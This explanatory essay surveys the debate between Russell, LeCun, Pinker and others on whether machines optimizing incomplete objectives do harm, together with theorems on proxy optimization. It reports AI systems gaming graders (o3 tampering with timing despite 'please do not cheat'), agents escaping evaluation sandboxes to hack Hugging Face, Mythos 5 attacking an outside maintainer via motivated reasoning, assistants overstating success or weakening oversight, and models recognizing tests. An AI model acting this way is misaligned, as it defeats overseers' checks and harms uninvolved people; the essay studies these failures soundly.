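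LeCun's use of the comparison also conflicts with his claim that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". He said that law occasionally fails to correct corporations and governments, and he called this failure, which nobody designed, a far more immediate existential threat than AI. Russell makes the same point with his example of fossil-fuel companies, but LeCun had already conceded it.

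### Rossi's middle position

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun about the coffee robot but with Russell that the underlying problem is difficult. She thought it would be odd to build a machine that can kill people or prevent them from turning it off without also giving it priorities, so that it understands that coffee is not worth a life. But she called aligning machines with human values a research challenge, and wanted any picture of future AI to include it. She was more optimistic than Russell that combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and concepts, could bring a solution closer.

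LeCun said that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behavior Russell feared. Rossi asked for more. She wanted a machine that understands how important coffee is, and such a machine must be able to compare coffee with things that no designer listed. Her reassurance therefore depended on unfinished research.

She also asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, and one of his examples was Google's photo-labeling software, which had tagged Black people as gorillas. He described its objective as minimizing total error. If every error counts equally, that label is no worse than mistaking a spaniel for a terrier. No one at Google wanted the result, and no one had to be incompetent in LeCun's sense to produce it. The harm was also visible and limited, as LeCun expects most such mistakes to be.

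### Is AI easy to control?

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope developed LeCun's point about editing machines. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023) quotes much of their reasoning and disagrees with it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope compare training AI to raising children. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably considerate. Engineers have more control, because they can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, calculate which changes would produce a desired behavior, and reset the system's memory to repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope also argue that a network could not easily keep a secret plan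 to kill people. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the connections to improve a network's score, would tend to take apart the circuits that held the plan and reuse them for something that raised the score. They also expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next.

Byrnes objects that engineers can inspect a language model without understanding it. Aircraft designers can probably soon explain why an airplane keeps pitching to the left, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work, even though every number inside the model is open to inspection. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, expected researchers to have good tools for such questions in less than ten years. Until they do, the problem also weakens LeCun's comparison with aviation, because engineers may have to correct failures without knowing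 their cause.

Byrnes's main reply is that an easy technical solution is not enough, because people may not use it. He expects that someone will build an AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly, whether to win a war, make a fortune or just see what happens. He also thinks the essay applies only to AI trained much as language models are. He expects future systems to keep changing their own connections as they work, as brains do, so a system that passed its safety tests yesterday would be somewhat different today. Belrose answered that the argument covers any AI whose internal connections engineers adjust directly, and that engineers can include continued learning in their experiments. The disagreement also matters for LeCun's view, because he thinks language models are a dead end and human-level AI needs a different design. Evidence that language models are easy to control is therefore less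 relevant to the machines he expects.

Sam Marks, another commenter, accepted most of the advantages that Belrose and Pope listed, but pointed out that they do not help if the reward itself is wrong. People reward answers that look good to them, so if a system can score higher by hiding errors than by avoiding them, precise control over training will only make it better at hiding them. Ryan Greenblatt questioned the claim about successive generations. The claim holds if each generation can make the next share human aims, but it may fail if each can only keep the next from causing a catastrophe, since the newer systems could be waiting to misbehave until they are given work that people cannot check.

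Pope had also argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI rapidly gains abilities in new fields and departs from human values. His essay won a $50,000 prize in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Three years later in Seoul, LeCun similarly said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and take over. Both men's arguments depend on something like this being true, because gradual change gives engineers time to find a fault before it becomes dangerous.

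### LeCun after the agents escaped

One of LeCun's arguments in 2019 was that the discussion was premature. Russell had argued that people can see the danger in a future machine pursuing its objective more successfully without knowing how it will do so. LeCun answered that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without using any objective.

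By 2026 companies were deploying AI agents that act in the world, and LeCun worried that these agents understood too little. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that almost none of them can predict the results of their actions, which "might be dangerous". In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but that "we will still be their boss" and will decide what they work on.

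In the same conversation, LeCun says that developers improve language models by training them on good answers to common questions, but that there is always a long tail of other questions this training doesn't cover, where the models can produce nonsense. This admission is awkward because he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune these models not to give dangerous answers. Both statements can be true if dangerous requests are mostly common ones, or if an occasional dangerous answer does little harm. Otherwise, he has described the same difficulty that Russell sees in adding prohibitions one at a time.

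A more serious test came in July 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. They present their account of the incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

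LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do. That last point is consistent with Russell's argument, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers to improve its grade is pursuing the grade, while the people who set the test wanted something else.

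The incident fits LeCun's picture of a new technology with early failures that engineers can study and fix. But in 2019 he argued that anyone able to build powerful machines would be competent enough to include the safeguards. He now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and those laboratories are building the most powerful machines.

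## Would an intelligent machine misread what people want?

LeCun relies on engineers to correct a machine that has the wrong objective. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, thinks a truly intelligent machine would not make the mistakes Russell describes. If he is right, the gap between the proxy and the true objective should matter less as machines get smarter, because a machine that understands people can work out what they left unsaid.

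### Brilliant machines that make idiotic mistakes

Pinker set out the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He considers stories in which a machine told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make paperclips turns human bodies into paperclips. He thinks these stories refute themselves because they depend on designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and on a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker holds that intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out from context what a speaker means, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities.

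On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steven Pinker gives the example of a self-driving car told to take the shortest route to the airport. The car does not cut diagonally across the city, mowing down people and fences, because that is not what anyone means by "the shortest route". He expects a general-purpose machine to be even better at weighing such considerations and calls single-minded pursuit of one goal "artificial stupidity".

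The car is a weak example because a route planner keeps to the roads by using a map its programmers gave it, whether or not it understands its passengers. This supports LeCun's claim that competent designers build in safeguards, but Pinker's argument also requires the machine to consider things its designers did not think of.

Russell challenged him on this in the Future of Life Institute's recorded conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He said that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish. By that definition no intelligent machine can go wrong, but the definition doesn't help anyone build one. The standard model produces optimizers, whether or not their objectives are right. Pinker answered that an optimizer with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell called the number of goals a red herring. A machine with many goals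 still has to trade them off, which amounts to ranking possible futures, and that ranking can leave things out just as a single goal can.

Even if everyone agreed to call a machine "competent" when it could plan, persuade and write software better than any person, Pinker would still have to show that such a machine could not ignore what people obviously want. His own views make that difficult. He dismisses the fear that smart machines will want to dominate people by appealing to David Hume, who held that reason cannot choose its own goals. Humans combine intelligence with a taste for power, he says, only because they evolved by competing with one another. By the same reasoning, intelligence does not bring a desire to do what people ask. A machine with the skill to interpret requests has reason to use it only if its goals call for it.

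Russell replied that testing can miss faults, as when Intel checked the Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a bug. He argued that to test a machine more powerful than humanity, people would have to simulate all the ways it could use the world to achieve its objective. Pinker answered that if the world is too complicated for people to predict a machine's failures, it is also too complicated for the machine to acquire the near-miraculous powers in the stories. That is a fair reply to stories about omniscient machines, but a machine could do serious harm with much less knowledge.

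Each man also made a concession. Pinker said he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict further development.

### Mitchell and the "dumb superintelligence"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticized Russell's carbon dioxide machine in a New York Times essay, *We Shouldn’t Be Scared by ‘Superintelligent A.I.’* (2019). She did not believe that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence while lacking their common sense. Critics call such a machine a "dumb superintelligence". Mitchell argued that reasoning, emotions, desires and a sense of self are closely integrated in human intelligence and not easily separated. In *Why AI Is Harder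 Than We Think* (2021), she added that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of pure rationality separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives.

Mitchell reaches much the same conclusion as Pinker from a nearly opposite premise. Pinker says that intelligence and goals are independent, while Mitchell doubts that they can be separated. Her argument therefore avoids the difficulty with Hume, but her evidence is about people, and engineers may be able to build machines whose abilities are far more uneven than ours.

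Mitchell's premise also brings back a danger that Pinker's excludes. If high intelligence comes with desires and a sense of autonomy, a machine may want things that conflict with what we want. The physicist David Deutsch argued along these lines in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, a conversation published by Walker. He said that a creative machine cannot be obedient, because it must be able to change its values while seeking solutions, and that forcing such machines to work for people could end in a slave revolt. Pinker asked why a machine built to compose melodies or find cures would want freedom unless someone gave it that goal. He preferred to build AI systems as tools rather than agents. Mitchell's and Pinker's premises contradict each other, so skeptics cannot use hers to rule out the dumb superintelligence and his to rule out the rebellious one.

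### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The standard reply to both of them is that a machine can understand an intention without being driven by it. A con artist has to understand exactly what his victims hope for, and he uses that knowledge to rob them. Rob Bensinger made this reply in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He pointed out that designers have to give a machine its goals before it is clever enough to understand what they meant. By the time it does understand, it already has other goals, which give it no reason to adopt the intended ones.

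In the toy boat race, with a discount factor of 0.999, circling the lagoon returned about 301 points and finishing the race returned at most 30. Suppose the program learns to read and finds a memo saying that its designers want it to finish. The memo gives the program new information about its designers but changes neither return, so the program keeps circling.

The memo would matter if it changed how many points the program expected. Suppose the designers stop any boat they see circling before it completes a lap, so that circling in front of them earns only 3 points. A program that understands the designers will then finish the race while they watch and circle when they don't, so its better understanding improves its behavior only under observation.

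Pinker could answer that nobody wants a machine like this. He told Russell that an engineer could program a phone to whine and refuse orders when its battery ran low, but that we wouldn't buy one. Similarly, companies that sell AI assistants have a strong incentive to train them to act on what users mean. This argument differs from the one based on the definition of intelligence, and it is better. But it relies on a prediction that developers will succeed in connecting a machine's understanding to its behavior, and that prediction could be false.

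*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) compared GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model with 175 billion parameters, with a model less than a hundredth of that size that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. People preferred the smaller model's answers. GPT-3 had learned more about language and the world, but OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. Knowledge alone did not make a model helpful, as the standard reply predicts, but a modest amount of training did, as Pinker would hope. However, that training used people's ratings, which are themselves a proxy for what people want.

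### Models that cheat and admit it

When Pinker and Russell spoke in 2020, AI systems still often misunderstood requests. Pinker complained that anyone who asked a voice assistant for music players without a camera got a list of players with discussions of their cameras. Current language models rarely misinterpret the word "without", so it is now possible to ask whether a system that understands a request will also carry it out.

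In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes giving models programming and AI research tasks that were scored automatically. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, OpenAI's model o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this matched the user's intentions, o3 said no. Unlike the CoastRunners program, which had no concept of what its designers wanted, o3 could say what the user wanted and that it had done something else.

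METR also tried changing the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Avoid reward hacking | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help researchers fight Alzheimer's | 70% |

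Differences this small may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behavior. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since "please do not cheat" is a clear request. The model's later admission is weaker evidence, because it shows only that o3 could recognize the problem when someone pointed it out, not that it was considering the user's wishes while it worked.

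*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which adapts METR's task and several others, also found o3 the most prone to such behavior, often despite instructions. Claude 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 did it less than Claude 3.7, which was released between them. All of these models can understand an instruction not to cheat, so the difference probably comes more from their training than from their comprehension. This is consistent with Pinker's hope that better training will solve the problem.

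OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested more directly what a model does when human instructions conflict with the scoring program. According to Rogero, they trained o3 on various assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the scoring program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly tended to follow the scoring program, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

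### A correct judgment that did not guide the action

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

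Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it direct questions.

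With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. (The investigators counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) Of the six other models compared, all but Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, also frequently went ahead in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

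The investigators also listed 15 types of reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated that they considered clearly invalid. The model cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. It sometimes cited the 2026 date, although Anthropic had released it that June. It also argued that no responsible tester would allow an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the test. Here the model correctly worked out what the testers would want, but treated it as evidence that they had given permission.

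All the invalid reasons supported continuing, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore doubt that a lack of ability explains them. They call the pattern motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favored conclusions that allow a model to finish its task. They had no access to the training details, so this remains a hypothesis. Their experiments also covered only cybersecurity tasks and relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning.

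Pinker and Mitchell could fairly call these arguments stupid, but both doubted that such stupidity could exist alongside great skill, and this model was good enough at hacking for a government to test it. The result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the standard reply, in which a machine knows throughout that it is doing wrong and does it anyway. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The models could judge correctly when asked but often didn't while pursuing the task, so designers who rely on a machine's understanding need it to use that understanding without being asked.

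The incidents of 2026 also bear on Pinker's claim that engineers do not hand power to systems they have not tested. AISI was testing its model, as he recommends, but the test itself gave the model access to strangers. Rogero describes a worse lapse at OpenAI, whose models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before the company noticed. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training the models. Within days the models had found another way to use the system, and soon afterward they attacked Hugging Face. Pinker had told Fridman that some engineers might be irresponsible and that the law should hold them to account, but his argument still assumes that lapses like these will be rare where the stakes are high.

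### Where understanding did improve behavior

When the investigators in the AISI experiments added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from all 25. Three is still too many, but the result shows that clearly stating what people want can change what a model does, even when a lot of evidence pointing to the same conclusion has not.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outside party to its final stage in 60 percent of runs, while Opus 5 did so in 1 percent. When Opus 5 stopped short, its main stated reason was that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 therefore behaved much as Pinker expects an intelligent machine to, recognizing an unstated limit and keeping to it.

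Ordinary use provides more support for him. Rogero cites a study by the research organization Transluce, which found flagrant or highly consequential cheating in nearly 2 percent of a set of real coding sessions. In these cases, the assistant overstated its success or weakened oversight. Most sessions had no cheating this severe, which helps explain why people use these products. But the figure also shows that customers will accept an assistant that sometimes acts against their wishes, so market pressure may not remove the remaining cases.

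Training can also improve behavior in one setting but not in another. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to reward hack became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, much as Mythos 5 answered questions well and then acted badly. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better, because the model was then following instructions when it exploited a flaw. It drew a different lesson from the same conduct depending on what it had been told people wanted. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and the method has known gaps. Other researchers are trying to teach models the reasons behind rules.

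Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 on the 100 challenges. Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack, and Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3 percent of runs. However, they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

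## Is it proved that optimizing an incomplete objective does harm?

A machine may know what people want and still optimize something else, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's tests. Russell expects a machine with an incomplete objective to push whatever the objective omits to an extreme, but he offered this as an observation rather than a theorem. Researchers have since proved several versions of this claim, though none shows that every incomplete objective does harm. Whether harm follows depends largely on how far the omitted things can decline and how good the world was to begin with.

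### A recommender with limited attention

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The world is a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring something the person values. The true objective is the person's utility, which rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes and changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

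The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and utility is the sum A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

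Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the system begin with a chronological or random ranking, which gives users plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose this means a start at (2, 2, 6, 6), and that no attribute can fall below zero. One possible course of events is:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
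| Utility back at its starting level | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to only 80 at the start, which is below the limit, so the system can at first raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being. Utility reaches 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the most that the limit allows. After that, each gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the resulting loss in diversity and well-being. The last step gives up a combined 2 points of diversity and well-being for a combined 0.14 points of revenue and engagement, and the system takes it because the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

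The proxy score rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from it that utility has started to fall. But the system already has 99 percent of the highest possible proxy score when utility falls back to its starting value of 16. If it had stopped there, the designers would have been no worse off than at the start. If it had stopped earlier, at (5, 5, 5, 5), they would have had the best result available.

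### Why the omitted attributes hit the floor

The last row of the table illustrates Theorem 1. If the proxy rises with each attribute it counts, and optimization brings the world to a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose the world has reached a final state but diversity is still above its minimum. The robot could lower diversity slightly and use the freed resources to increase ad revenue. This would raise the proxy, so that state could not have been final.

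Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state may still be optimal. If the person cares very little about the omitted attributes, it may be best to have them at their minimum.

Theorem 2 is about how bad the result can be, and it needs a condition called compactness. Leaving the floors aside for now, compactness means roughly that if we start from any state the resource limit allows and keep changing the world in one direction, we eventually either run out of resources or push utility below a chosen level, however low that level is. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some further conditions on how costs and benefits add up.

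If the states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set, then optimizing any incomplete proxy ends at or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Compactness guarantees that one of the states reaching the chosen level has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, as long as the floor leaves room, the robot can raise the proxy score further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising an included one. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy ends up outside it too, whatever algorithm it uses. Compactness is also necessary for the result, because without it at least one incomplete proxy can avoid this outcome.

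*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows the role of the floor with a simpler example. Utility is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each additional unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The world starts at (3, 3), with utility 6. A robot that maximizes only happiness moves it to about (4.25, 0), which lowers utility to about 4.25.

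Now suppose that beauty could fall to −10. The robot would push it all the way down just to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would end at about −5.7. With a floor of −1,000, it would again push beauty to the floor for almost no gain in happiness, and utility would end at about −996.

The recommender cannot go wrong this badly. Its resource limit applies to the sum of the attributes' squares, and −3 has the same square as 3, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. Utility therefore ends at 14.1 however low the floors are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but it does not strictly qualify, because the theorem requires resource use to rise with each attribute over its whole range.

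The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, noticed how much depends on such requirements. One wrote that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" (published reviews, NeurIPS, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020). The same reviewer reduced Theorem 2 to something close to a tautology: moving very far must eventually make things very bad, unless there is a way to move very far without making things very bad. They still thought it useful to turn intuitions into theorems.

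### Is the world worse than before?

Neth makes two criticisms of Theorem 2. The first is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. If the happiness example starts at (2, 2) instead of (3, 3), utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the robot does some good even though it destroys all the beauty. The recommender also does good if it starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), where utility rises from 12 to 14.1.

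The other criticism is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. If every state has a utility of at least −100, for example, the robot can lower an attribute forever without leaving the set of states that meet that threshold. But the robot can still do harm when utility has a lower limit. Neth rescales utility in the happiness example with an S-shaped curve, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the robot still drives the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but compactness no longer holds. This gap is serious because someone who regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome has a utility function with a lowest value, so Theorem 2 does not apply to the disaster that Russell and LeCun argue about.

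Neth keeps Theorem 1 and proposes two replacements for compactness. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest possible utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the robot ends with all the omitted attributes at their floors, so it cannot end in one of these states. The recommender meets this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). But Minimal Balance shows only that the robot misses the best result, and such a robot can still be useful.

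Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The robot must then make the world worse than it was at the start. The happiness example meets this condition when it starts from (3, 3), because utility without any beauty cannot exceed 4.25, but not when it starts from (2, 2).

Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The recommender's start at (2, 2, 6, 6) doesn't meet the condition, because with either well-being or diversity at zero, the other three attributes could each be about 5.77, for a utility of 17.3, which is more than the starting 16. Utility still falls to 14.1, because the proxy omits both attributes and both end at zero. A start at (4, 4, 5, 5), with a utility of 18, does meet the condition. It is easier to show that an incomplete proxy will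 do harm when the world is already in a better state.

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on facts about the world, so it can't be proved by mathematics alone. Neth finds it plausible and gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Slightly less significant papers may be worth it if there are many more of them, but no number of papers can make up for a complete lack of significance. The condition is easy to believe when a proxy omits something essential that the system could use up, such as breathable air. It is much less obvious for a system with a narrow job, which may be unable to reduce anything important to its minimum.

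Actual Balance also requires less of human values than compactness does. It needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Neth notes that the ranking can leave some pairs of states uncompared. That partly answers Spizzirri's objection that values have no common measure. People who cannot say whether a freer society is better than a more equal one can still agree that both are better than a society with no liberty.

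It is also sensible to compare the outcome with what people would have achieved without the system, which is the standard Marklund and colleagues use. Suppose the recommender's designers could have raised utility from 16 to 18 by hand. A system that raised it only to 17 would be detrimental by that standard, even though it improved on the start.

### Counting everything, but with the wrong weights

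Even a proxy that includes every attribute can get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the recommender's proxy is 10A + B + C + D. Optimization then ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), where no attribute is at its floor but utility is only 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that results from ignoring diversity and well-being altogether.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If the attributes cannot grow without limit, then for practically any state in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and whose optimization leads to that state. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its proxy counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies lead it to serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all,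 even though more satisfaction would always raise its score. Such proxies still prevent pure waste, since the system never ends in a state where it could have more of one attribute without having less of the other.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. They expect most natural proxies would serve people well after strong enough alignment training.

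### Hackable does not mean hacked

The results above depend on a resource limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) need no such limit in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which covers any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return on the proxy while lowering the return on the true objective.

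They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is really worth 1 point. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and none for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. Leaving something out is therefore sometimes safe.

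This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin and clean the attic on heads, and another is always to clean the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy averages half a point on the proxy, and the kitchen policy scores zero. But the kitchen policy is really worth 1 point and the coin-tossing policy only half a point, so the proxy that omits the kitchen is now hackable too.

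Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. A reward function is trivial if every policy gets the same return from it. When a system may use any policy, including random ones, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true objective is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order.

The proof is simplest for a system that can pick a policy by chance at the start and then stick to it:

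1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable. Then some policy is best by both measures, and some policy is worst by both.
2. By mixing these two in different proportions, the system can get any return between the worst and the best.
3. Take any other policy. Some mixture has the same true return as this policy, and some mixture has the same proxy return.
4. If these are different mixtures, take the one halfway between them. It is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, so the proxy is hackable after all.
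5. The two mixtures must therefore be identical. Since this holds for every policy, both measures rank all policies in the same order.

A longer argument covers systems whose choices depend only on the current state. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help either, because these sets still contain policies that differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

If a system chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must differ in more than one respect. Skalse's summary of *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that these proxies exist essentially because one can change the true objective very slightly without reversing any ranking on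 the list. The finite case therefore offers little comfort, since such a proxy is hardly simpler to write than the true objective.

This result is the most general, but it shows the least about harm. A single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if their true returns barely differ and no training process would ever find them. The definition also includes cases that nobody should worry about. A robot's reward for washing dishes is hackable because the robot would score badly if it solved climate change instead. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established the claim that, because machines tend to seek power, even slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic.

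*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how often optimizing a hackable proxy lowers the true return. The researchers generated many small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, each with a true reward function and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return ended lower than it had been at some earlier stage. Nearly all the proxies tested count as hackable, so most hackable proxies in the experiment did not produce a decline. The percentage does not carry over to real systems, because the researchers drew their rewards at random, whereas designers choose proxies with a purpose. Even when the true return fell from its peak, it did not necessarily fall below its starting level.

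A less strict definition would be more informative about harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes one from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true objective under a reference policy is hackable only if fully optimizing it gives a lower true return than that policy does. If the reference policy is what people do now, this is much the same test as Neth's comparison with the starting point.

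### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 describes where optimization ends, but not how fast it gets there or what happens on the way. The recommender may spend years near (5, 5, 5, 5), or the robot may make things worse from its first step. Neth recalls Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to hope we are all dead before the proxies fail. That is reasonable, but designers cannot use a long-run theorem to work out whether the proxies will fail in a week or a century. The theorem also doesn't show that a system will ever optimize hard enough to reach the harmful stage.

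The model also forces a trade-off between every pair of attributes once resources run out, but real attributes often support each other. If users leave when a community turns nasty, protecting the community helps revenue, so a recommender that counts only revenue may still do it. The model also fixes the resource limit, while much of the hope for AI is that it will make resources go further. Suppose a better system raised the recommender's limit from 100 to 400. Optimizing A + B would then end at about (14.1, 14.1, 0, 0), with a utility of 28.3, well above the old maximum of 20 but well below the 40 that the new limit allows. This improvement depends on adding the attributes together, so that enough revenue can make up for a community with no well-being. If well-being is essential, more resources do not help, because the robot still spends nothing on it.

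Finally, the theorems about harm assume a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under further conditions, utility rises if people keep revising the proxy or if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Russell can cite Theorems 1 and 2 against giving a machine an incomplete objective and never revising it, but LeCun does not propose that.

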